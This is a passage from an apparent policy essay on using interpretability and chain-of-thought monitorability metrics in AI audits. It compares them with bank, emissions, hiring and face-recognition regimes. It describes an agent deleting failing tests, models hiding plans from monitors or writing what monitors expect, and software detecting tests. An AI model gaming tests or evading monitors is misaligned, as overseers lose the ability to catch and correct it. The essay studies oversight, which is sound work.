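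Even a reliable SAEBench score would measure the wrong thing for an audit, because it evaluates the autoencoder as a whole, whereas a developer's safety argument is likely to depend on one or two features. Suppose a developer reports that the feature labelled "deception" never activated during testing. Lan and colleagues describe a known fault, absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept, typically because a more specific feature activates instead. Before relying on the developer's result, an auditor would need to know how often the "deception" feature activates on deception the developer has planted.

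### Internal evidence in an audit report

Labels such as "deception" are easy to read and easy to quote. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested what happens when an automated auditor receives them. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Some reports relied on notes about the passage itself, and others on records of the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B, including autoencoder features. Human reviewers, who had first written their own briefs on the passages, scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5:

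| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

The auditor cited about 10 items per report when it had internal evidence and about 4 when it had notes on the text. More citations did not mean better support, since the auditor still cited nearly 10 items per report in a control condition where Yoo gave it internal evidence from a different passage. In 39 of the 60 control reports, the auditor's conclusions were largely correct but it seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 reports contained any warning that the evidence was weak.

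The experiment gave internal evidence little chance to help, because the passage alone was enough to write a good report and what happens inside Gemma has little bearing on what a law requires. Internal evidence ought to matter more when the question is why a model behaved as it did. The auditor was also a small model, and Yoo did not test whether a human expert would make the same mistake. Still, an audit protocol could borrow the control by giving the assessor a few files with mismatched evidence and checking whether the assessor notices.

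Yoo also ran a stricter patching test for a related ability, telling whether a text states an obligation. The signal appeared in layers 7 and 8 with one wording of the instructions but in no layer with another. The readable labels in the reports did not show how narrow the evidence was.

### Can a metric recognise faithful reasoning?

A language model can explain its answer in words, which is far more convenient than a circuit, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test metrics for such explanations on cases where the right verdict is known. They give two copies of a model different false facts. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one copy should answer no because she is a researcher, and the other no because she is a lawyer. The researcher explanation is therefore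 faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

The resulting score, diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a metric rates the faithful explanation higher. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%. Zaman and Srivastava tested five metrics for reasoning written before the answer. Four alter the text and measure the change in the model's confidence in its answer. A larger drop counts as a sign of faithfulness for three of these, and a smaller drop does for the fourth, paraphrasing. The fifth metric, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

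| Metric | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 83% / 89% | 56% / 81% | 63% / 84% | 68% / 59% |
| Cut the reasoning short | 76% / 84% | 53% / 86% | 57% / 72% | 47% / 44% |
| Insert mistakes | 53% / 43% | 59% / 64% | 61% / 58% | 54% / 40% |
| Paraphrase | 56% / 53% | 54% / 43% | 43% / 39% | 45% / 53% |
| CC-SHAP | 56% / 60% | 32% / 94% | 54% / 51% | 44% / 49% |

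Replacing the reasoning with dots worked best overall, but its success depended on the task and the model. The extreme contrast for CC-SHAP on analogies may partly reflect a fault in the test. The false facts often failed to take hold on that task, probably because they contradicted well-known capitals, so the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful. The gaps between the models on counting are harder to dismiss as a fault in the test.

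Turning a score into a pass or fail can destroy the information in it. On Qwen, Zaman and Srivastava also tried a yes-or-no version of the dots test, which records only whether the answer changed. It scored at most 50% on each of the four tasks, while the graded version scored between 56% and 83%. A conformity clause that accepted an explanation if removing it changed the answer would have done no better than chance.

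The dots test also depends on the model needing its written reasoning. If a more capable model can solve the problem without it, removing the text changes nothing, and the test gives a poor score even to an accurate account. This is a minor problem with a 7-billion-parameter model on a hard question, but it becomes more serious as models improve.

### Measuring whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour

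Safety teams often have a narrower aim than faithfulness. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program that fails its tests and decides to delete the tests instead. Its written reasoning may leave out much of what influenced the decision, but if it includes the plan to delete the tests, a monitor can stop the agent in time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well overseers can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm.

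OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the datasets, the code for the main metric and a correction for test cases in which random noise swamps the result. The metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases the monitor flags) × (share of good cases it leaves alone)

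A monitor that catches 90% of the agents that delete tests and wrongly stops 20% of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every agent scores 1 × 0 = 0. The code and most of the data are public, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, which makes this metric more reproducible than most circuit metrics. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so an auditor would need to know which monitor the developer used.

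A model could also learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, even though they often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It called the test an early warning and acknowledged that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan.

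### A measure that ages with the models

By November, OpenAI had found that models better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn first, are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. In the March study, however, one 7-billion-parameter model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

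Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have better control over what their reasoning shows.

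This failure differs in kind from the ones in SAEBench. OpenAI's tests may have measured what they were meant to in March, and a developer could have justified a threshold with good data. But the threshold assumed that a model has to write out its plans for difficult tasks and cannot easily disguise them. Once both assumptions weaken, a score based on easy test cases can stay high while the monitor misses the plans that matter. Standards take years to write, and several generations of models can appear in that time. A clause on monitorability would therefore have to require both a new score and fresh evidence that the test still works for each new model.

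### What developers report in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. In March 2026, OpenAI committed to including figures on monitorability and control of reasoning in the system cards for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The card for GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of this, because its results were unfavourable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, reports that the model was much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI attributed the change to greater capability and ruled out two other causes, the model's new architecture and direct training pressure on its reasoning. The architecture includes recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model produces a word. The post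 objects that OpenAI did not consider that the training data may now contain many accounts of how laboratories monitor their models, which could also explain the change.

OpenAI used the metrics to report a weakness in its own safeguards, and no score decided whether it could release the model. An outside reader can still do little to check the explanation, because separating the effect of capability from that of architecture or data would require training comparable models without each change, and only the developer can afford to do that.

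In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that every frontier laboratory should publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. Outsiders could then see the trend before a new model is released, instead of learning about it from the system card.

### Supporting evidence or a required score?

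One reason to require a monitorability score is that a laboratory reporting voluntarily can stop publishing its figures when they fall, or switch to a test that gives a better number. A common metric would let the AI Office compare developers, and a minimum score would give it grounds to intervene before a model became impossible to oversee. A required score might also slow the race between companies into unmonitorability that, Constantin reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned about.

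But a required minimum could make models less monitorable. The easiest way to raise a monitorability score may be to train the model until its reasoning looks transparent to the monitor, and this could teach it to write what the monitor expects. OpenAI lists direct pressure on the reasoning among the ways monitorability could deteriorate, and has committed not to apply any. A legal pass mark would give every developer a reason to apply it. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, so a rule about monitorability alone could keep a better-behaved model off the market.

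A required score is even further off for circuits and sparse autoencoders. An auditor cannot fail a developer over a circuit when an equally reasonable analysis would have led to the opposite conclusion, and the SAEBench metrics do not measure the quality of the particular features a safety case depends on.

These methods can provide useful supporting evidence well before their metrics are reliable, provided they lead to something an auditor can check. If an agent's reasoning includes a plan to delete the failing tests, investigators can check the logs to see whether it did. If a developer claims that a certain circuit makes the model refuse dangerous requests, the auditor can ask for a demonstration that switching off the circuit stops the refusals and switching off a random one of the same size does not. Finding a problem deserves more weight here than finding none. Reasoning that contains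 no sign of a plan is weak reassurance about a model that can plan without writing the plan down, and UK AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace the written reasoning that is disappearing.

Loose use of supporting evidence also causes problems, as in Yoo's reports full of irrelevant citations. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that would catch some of this. Under these guidelines, researchers should run their method on random models, try inputs chosen to break the explanation, report cases where it fails, and intervene in the model instead of relying on correlations. Lan and colleagues want the research community to develop such rules on an open platform and revise them as methods change, and they warn against treating them as a definitive checklist. They also say that an audit system of this kind should be tested and refined in practice before anyone adopts or trusts it.

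On present evidence, requiring developers to report a metric is easier to defend than requiring a minimum score. The report could cover the method, the monitor, the settings, the uncertainty and any decline since the previous model. Such a rule would stop developers from quietly dropping a metric, and would put much less pressure on them to train for the score. But a developer whose new model was far harder to monitor could comply by reporting that fact. The AI Office would then have to decide, without a threshold, whether the remaining safeguards were enough.

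## What happened when other audit regimes adopted a metric?

Regulators wrote metrics into the rules for banks, cars and hiring long before anyone proposed a pass mark for AI explanations. Banks, carmakers and employers had considerable control over the numbers regulators saw, and each metric proved less informative than its designers had hoped. The metric for face recognition software, where developers had much less control over their scores, worked comparatively well.

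### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against possible losses. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate much of this requirement with their own models. Each model estimates value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The required capital is a multiple of a ten-day version of this figure, so a bank that underestimates its risk can hold less capital.

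The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) introduced a check on these models. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, which are the days when it lost more than its one-day estimate. A sound model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

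P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. A sound model has an 8.1% chance of zero exceptions, 20.5% of one, 25.7% of two, 21.5% of three and 13.4% of four, which add up to 89.2%. It therefore has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more and leaving the green zone. The last column of the table gives the chances for a faulty model whose estimate covers losses on only 97% of days.

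| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Sound model (99%) | Faulty model (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% gives an estimate about a fifth too low, and one that covers 98% gives an estimate about 12% too low. The 98% model still stays green 43.9% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more of these models but would also penalise more models that are sound. If three exceptions were enough to fail, a sound model would fail 45.7% of the time.

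The Committee concluded that no single threshold would keep both kinds of error low, so it added the yellow zone. A bank in this zone normally needs more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The supervisor considers what caused the exceptions, such as wrongly reported positions, an imprecise model or bad luck. In the red zone, the capital increase is almost automatic. Even so, a sound model tested in five separate years has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once.

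The bank supplies both the risk estimate and the profit figure it is compared with, and researchers have found problems with each. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that many US and international banks included fees, commissions and trading within the day in their profit figures, though the risk estimate covers none of these. Suppose the estimate is €10 million and the bank's positions lose €11 million on a day when it earns €2 million in fees. The bank records a loss of €9 million, which is below the estimate, so it reports no exception. Frésard and colleagues conclude that such data can lead to faulty models being accepted. The Committee had warned in 1996 that fee income could hide problems, and had urged banks to develop a second test based on unchanged positions.

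A bank can also set the estimate too low on purpose. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Overall, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected of sound models. But the average was 0.09 in the calm years before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when the estimates were much too low.

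The crisis surprised almost everyone, so those numbers alone are not evidence of bad faith. Begley and colleagues therefore controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Raising capital is most expensive for banks that have little, so they gain the most from a low risk estimate, and any penalty comes later.

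Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A bank that has already left the green zone has less to lose by under-reporting its risk. Persistently bad models could explain some of the difference, but model quality is unlikely to fall sharply between four exceptions and five.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now lists the 1996 framework as superseded. It published a revised market-risk standard in January 2016, according to Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). The new standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Value-at-risk ignores how large the worst losses are, so two banks could both report a value-at-risk of €10 million even if, on days when losses exceeded that figure, one typically lost €11 million and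 the other €100 million. Supervisors still count these exceptions to value-at-risk as a check on the models, because an average of rare losses is harder to test.

The revised standard also requires banks to compare the daily profit or loss from the risk model with the figure from their full pricing system. Well-hedged trading desks tended to fail the 2016 version because their daily results are small, so the Committee replaced it in 2019. One of the new measures is a rank correlation, with results above 0.80 in the green zone and those below 0.70 in the red. The comparison is probably the closest banking rules come to a faithfulness threshold, since it tests a simplified model against the system it is supposed to represent.

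### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

Until 2017, the European Union tested new cars on the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory for just under 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of gentle acceleration, steady speeds and stops, while instruments measured its emissions per kilometre. The limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, fell from 180 milligrams per kilometre for new diesel models in 2009 to 80 in 2014. For carbon dioxide, each manufacturer had to meet an average across all the cars it sold, not a limit for each car. Manufacturers paid for the tests and could choose which member state's authority would approve the car.

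Because manufacturers knew every second of the test cycle in advance, they could design cars to do well on it. They could also legally prepare the test car to use less fuel, for example by pumping up the tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by less than 10% for new cars in 2001 and by about 40% in 2015. By then, a car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would typically have used about 7.

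In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the emission controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by using on-board equipment to measure emissions on ordinary roads, which the official test did not require.

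From September 2017, the EU phased in a longer, faster laboratory cycle with stricter rules on preparing the car. It also added a road test for pollutants, in which a portable analyser measures the exhaust as the car drives on urban, rural and motorway roads. The rules limit temperature, altitude and driving style, but no two trips are identical, so a manufacturer cannot design a car around one exact driving pattern.

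Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, so the EU set a looser limit for road tests. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a new diesel. The EU later reduced this multiple to 1.43, with the extra 0.43 as a margin for measurement error, and then to 1.1. Lawmakers also gave the European Commission the power to test cars already on sale and to fine manufacturers.

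The new laboratory cycle gave manufacturers a reason to overstate their emissions. Future carbon dioxide targets depended on their early results, so higher results would make later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring higher emissions than they had measured. The gap between official and real-world emissions has also narrowed but remains. According to on-board fuel meters, petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because those figures assumed that drivers would charge their cars more often than they do.

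### A hiring ratio with no pass mark

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US agencies adopted common guidelines on employee selection on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the selection rate for one sex, racial or ethnic group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the 80% threshold.

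The rule is a screening test. An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still argue that its procedure is related to the job, and a higher ratio does not rule out discrimination. The result also depends on whether the tester counts selections or rejections. A tool that rejects 1% of men and 20% of women has an impact ratio of 0.80/0.99 = 0.81, which is above the threshold, although it rejects women 20 times as often.

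The EEOC now plans to drop the guidelines that contain the rule. National Law Review reports that the agency projected in its agenda final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

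New York City used the same ratio in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Its supporters hoped that publicity, applicants' choices and the threat of action under other laws would encourage employers to use fairer tools.

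Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions, and each employer judges whether its tool does. In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law did not apply to them. The study uses "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one.

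Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But some auditors reported that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. People suing an employer could use a published audit as evidence, so clients with bad results had the strongest reason to withhold them. In interviews for a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, scored below 0.8.

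*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later analysed 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* had about 30 ratios each, so if nine in every 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of such reports would include at least one.

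The audits were also hard to compare, even though the metric is a simple division. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so a ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some audits used invented applicants, including one audit that took their scores from a random number generator. For tools that score applicants, the law counts how many in each group score above the median. That count may have little to do with an employer's decisions if the employer interviews only the top tenth.

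Missing data created even more uncertainty. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case calculation to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share was still 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the others.

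According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules for auditing AI hiring tools leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

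The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes should improve enforcement, but they do not add a pass mark or let the city identify every employer that should have published an audit.

### Photographs that developers never see

Face recognition software can search for a person by comparing a new photograph with a database of known faces. One important metric is the false negative identification rate, the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. A system can lower this rate by accepting weaker matches, but it will then produce more false positives, so testers report the rate at a stated level of false positives. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC achieved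 0.15%, or 15 misses in 10,000 such searches.

NIST leaves the choice of metric open in its advice on explanations, but it tests face recognition software itself. Developers submit compiled software with a standard interface, and NIST tests it as a black box. In one evaluation, the main dataset contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, and NIST did not share it with the developers. NIST lists accuracy results beside developers' names but sets no pass mark, so a border agency and a police force can each decide what accuracy they need.

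In its 2018 evaluation, NIST tested 127 face recognition algorithms from 45 developers and reported "massive gains in accuracy" since 2013. Neural networks improved enormously in those years, so the metric can't account for all of the gains. But the test gave developers a common measure of progress and technical feedback after each phase. Developers could use that feedback to tune their software to the test, but with millions of unseen portraits, the easiest way to score better was to get better at recognising portraits.

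NIST has also changed its face recognition evaluations over time. An earlier test covered ten providers and photographs of nearly four million people. Later tests added webcam pictures, side views and press photographs. A low average error can hide much higher errors for some groups, and in 2019 NIST published a report on how the performance of nearly 200 algorithms differed across demographic groups. According to *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST has since split the programme into one track for verifying identity and another for analysing images.

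Good results on these tests do not guarantee good results elsewhere. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* points out that performance in deployment depends on what the user needs. An algorithm that is very accurate on well-lit portraits may still fail on a blurred image from a shop's security camera.

### Where explanation metrics fit

The table compares these cases with explanation metrics for a high-risk system that the provider assesses itself, such as the loan software.

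| Case | Is there ground truth? | Who runs the test? | Are the conditions predictable? | Is the metric revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading risk | Yes, daily profits and losses | The bank, under supervision | The rule is, the markets are not | Yes, but slowly |
| Car emissions, old cycle | Yes, emissions on the road | Laboratories that the manufacturer pays | Almost completely | Yes, mainly after a scandal |
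| Hiring, Local Law 144 | For selection rates, but not for whether a decision was fair | An auditor that the employer pays | Largely, and the data can be selective | Not so far |
| Face recognition | Yes, people's identities | NIST | The task is, the photographs are not | Yes, regularly |
| Explanation metrics | Rarely, for complex models | The provider | Yes, if a standard fixes the settings | Often in research, but no standard has fixed one yet |

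The most serious difference between interpretability metrics and these earlier metrics is the lack of ground truth. Banks could underestimate their risk, but Begley and colleagues could still count the losses that followed. Volkswagen's software could cheat a laboratory test, but an analyser attached to the exhaust on a public road still measured the car's actual emissions. No comparable measurement exposes an unfaithful loan table, so outsiders would have to test the model again with a method whose own validity is in doubt.

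A few explanations can be checked against a known answer, including those of plain weighted sums and of models with known faults, such as the discriminatory models that Rawal and colleagues used. Testing a metric on such models is like calibrating an exhaust analyser on a gas of known composition. It can expose a poor metric, but a metric that works on a model built for testing may still fail on a bank's own model.

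The hiring ratio is a closer parallel because it is also only indirect evidence of what the law is meant to address. A ratio, whether low or high, does not establish whether discrimination occurred, just as a faithfulness score does not establish whether an applicant can understand the reasons for a refusal. But the ratio has a plain meaning, which faithfulness scores lack. If auditors could not calculate a ratio consistently, they would probably find it even harder to agree on baselines, subsets and perturbations without a detailed test method.

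Much like a bank with its own risk model, the provider of the loan software makes the modelling choices, calculates the score and benefits from a good result. But supervisors regularly receive a bank's exceptions and can raise its capital requirement, while a market surveillance authority might never ask for the provider's file.

An authority could copy much of NIST's procedure. Deletion and stability tests need only inputs and outputs, so a provider could submit its model and explanation software as a black box. The shared dataset would be harder to copy. Every face recognition system accepts photographs, but one lender's model may use twelve features and another's forty, with different definitions of income or debt. The authority would need separate test data for almost every provider, or would have to compare only systems with a common set of inputs.

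The car case is a useful warning because emissions tests were predictable, and tests of AI explanations could be too. Many explanation metrics rely on artificial applicants. Software could detect these records and behave differently when it received them, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. Testing with real applicants would make this harder, but a provider could still legally design its explanations around a published baseline, as carmakers designed cars around the driving cycle.

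A European standard would also be harder to revise than NIST's sets of photographs, because no product loses its legal status when NIST adds a new set. If a harmonised standard changed its faithfulness metric, some explanations that had passed might fail, so providers would have a reason to resist the change. The record of the new driving cycle suggests that they would also look for an advantage in the changeover.

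NIST chose the data, ran the software and published the results under the developers' names. Under New York's Local Law 144, employers decided whether the law applied to them, paid the auditor and, in practice, could keep a bad result to themselves. This difference better explains why NIST's tests worked than the lack of a pass mark for developers to aim at, since Local Law 144 has no pass mark either.

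## How could a standard use explanation metrics?

A committee drafting a standard for loan software could handle explanation metrics in four ways. It could set one pass mark on a faithfulness score for every provider, or let each provider choose a metric, justify the choice and declare the result. It could use a sanity check only to reject bad explanations, or require a documented process but no score. The table compares these designs on the three things an auditor needs from a metric, and on whether they meet the European Commission's demand for criteria that assessors can verify objectively.

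| Design | Valid? | Reproducible? | Justifiable pass mark? | Verifiable criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass mark for all | Uncertain, especially for models with joint effects | Yes, with fixed settings | Not on present evidence | Yes |
| Metric the provider chooses | Depends on the provider's argument | For one system, but scores are not comparable between providers | Only if the provider has evidence | The declaration is, the justification is harder to check |
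| Check that can only reject | Yes, for a few serious faults | Yes, with enough cases | Yes, if the explanation only has to beat chance | Yes |
| Documented process | Only indirectly | Assessors may disagree | None to justify | The records are, their quality is harder to check |

### One pass mark for every provider

The first design could be a one-sentence requirement that tables of contributions reach an average faithfulness correlation of at least 0.70, where the best possible score is 1. If the standard also fixed the metric's settings, any competent laboratory could check the result.

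The number is much harder to defend. When features act jointly, even the best possible table may score low. The published experiments also do not show whether loan officers do better with tables that score 0.70 than with those that score 0.60.

A single pass mark would also favour simple models. On a scorecard that adds up points, replacing a feature changes the total by exactly the difference in points, so a table of those differences scores 1 without explanation software. Some researchers would welcome that. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues credit the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with making a thorough case for models that people can understand directly. They say developers choose opaque models mainly because of an observed trade-off between performance and interpretability.

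If a scorecard predicts defaults nearly as well as a neural network, Rudin's position is hard to fault for lending, since nobody has to estimate what the model did. But a rule that every lender must use a scorecard would be a design standard, and the AI Act leaves the type of model to the provider. A standard could instead require the provider to build a scorecard from the same data and report how much less accurate it is than the provider's model. With a dozen features, this takes little work. The comparison would be less useful for photographs or free text, where a scorecard is rarely a serious alternative. Officers can also misread a scorecard, so a provider that used one would still have to check that officers understood it.

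### When a score is too close to call

Testing laboratories regularly get results close to a limit. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document its decision rule, which describes how it accounts for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, advises agreeing on the rule before taking measurements, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

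The mathematics comes from JCGM 106, an international guide that the legal metrology organisation OIML has republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide separates the limit for the true value from the limit for the measured value. The gap between them, called a guard band, works as a safety margin.

The following figures are illustrative. A standard sets a pass mark of 0.70, and a laboratory measures an average faithfulness correlation of 0.76. The laboratory estimates a standard uncertainty of 0.020 from the sample of applicants, 0.010 from random seeds and 0.039 from the choice of baseline. It combines them by adding their squares, then doubles the result to cover about 95% of the plausible values:

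Combined uncertainty = √(0.020² + 0.010² + 0.039²) = 0.045

Expanded uncertainty U = 2 × 0.045 = 0.09

Lower bound = 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67

The lower bound is below 0.70, so a cautious rule withholds the pass. ILAC's guidelines give the highest risk of a wrong pass under each of several common rules, assuming that measurement errors follow a normal distribution:

| Decision rule | Score needed to pass | Highest risk of a wrong pass | Result for 0.76 |
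|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance, with no guard band | 0.70 | 50% | Pass |
| Guard band of 0.83 × U | 0.775 | 5% | No pass |
| Guard band of U | 0.79 | 2.5% | No pass |
| Four outcomes, with a guard band of U | 0.79 | 2.5% | Conditional pass |

Under the last rule, a conditional pass means the result is above the limit but within the guard band. For a score of 0.76, the risk that the true value is below 0.70 is about 9%. A regulator might accept that risk for a table that only loan officers see, but reject it for one used to decide whether a product may go on sale.

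Caution also disadvantages providers. If a system's true score were 0.76, a laboratory with this much uncertainty would measure 0.79 or more only about a quarter of the time, so the strictest rule would usually fail a system that deserved to pass. ILAC points out that a pass-or-fail rule designed to reduce the risk to consumers always increases the risk to producers. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, so a committee would still have to make that choice after doing the calculations.

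Simple acceptance is also a recognised rule. According to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, the 2009 edition of the guidance mainly presented guard bands, while the current one covers both approaches. But simple acceptance does not penalise careless testing unless there is a limit on the uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, includes a "constrained" version that applies only when the uncertainty is below a set limit.

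If the guard band depends on the laboratory's own uncertainty, a provider that tests its own software can pass more easily by reporting a smaller uncertainty, much as banks gained by reporting less risk. Anti-doping rules avoid this problem because, as ILAC describes, every anti-doping laboratory uses the same guard band, whatever its own uncertainty. A standard for explanations could do the same, once several laboratories had tested the same software and established how much their scores usually differ.

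### Is the baseline a source of error?

In the example, the provider would still not pass with more data. Even if it tested every applicant and removed all the random variation, the choice of baseline would leave an expanded uncertainty of 0.078 and a lower bound of 0.68.

It is also doubtful whether the baseline belongs in the calculation. JCGM 106 applies to a property defined precisely enough to have "an essentially unique true value". The length of a steel block meets that condition once the temperature is specified, but a faithfulness correlation without a specified baseline does not, because changing the baseline changes which property of the model is measured. Averaging results across baselines and calling their spread "uncertainty" would make measurements of different properties look like imprecise measurements of the same one.

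If the standard fixed the baseline, only the applicants and the random seeds would contribute to the uncertainty. U would fall to about 0.045, and a score of 0.76 would pass with a lower bound of 0.715. But a score of 0.71 with that baseline would fail, even if other reasonable baselines gave 0.80. The committee would have reduced the technical uncertainty, but it would have to defend its choice of baseline. Mahale's rule for circuit claims takes the opposite approach and counts how many defensible analyses agree.

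### Letting the provider choose

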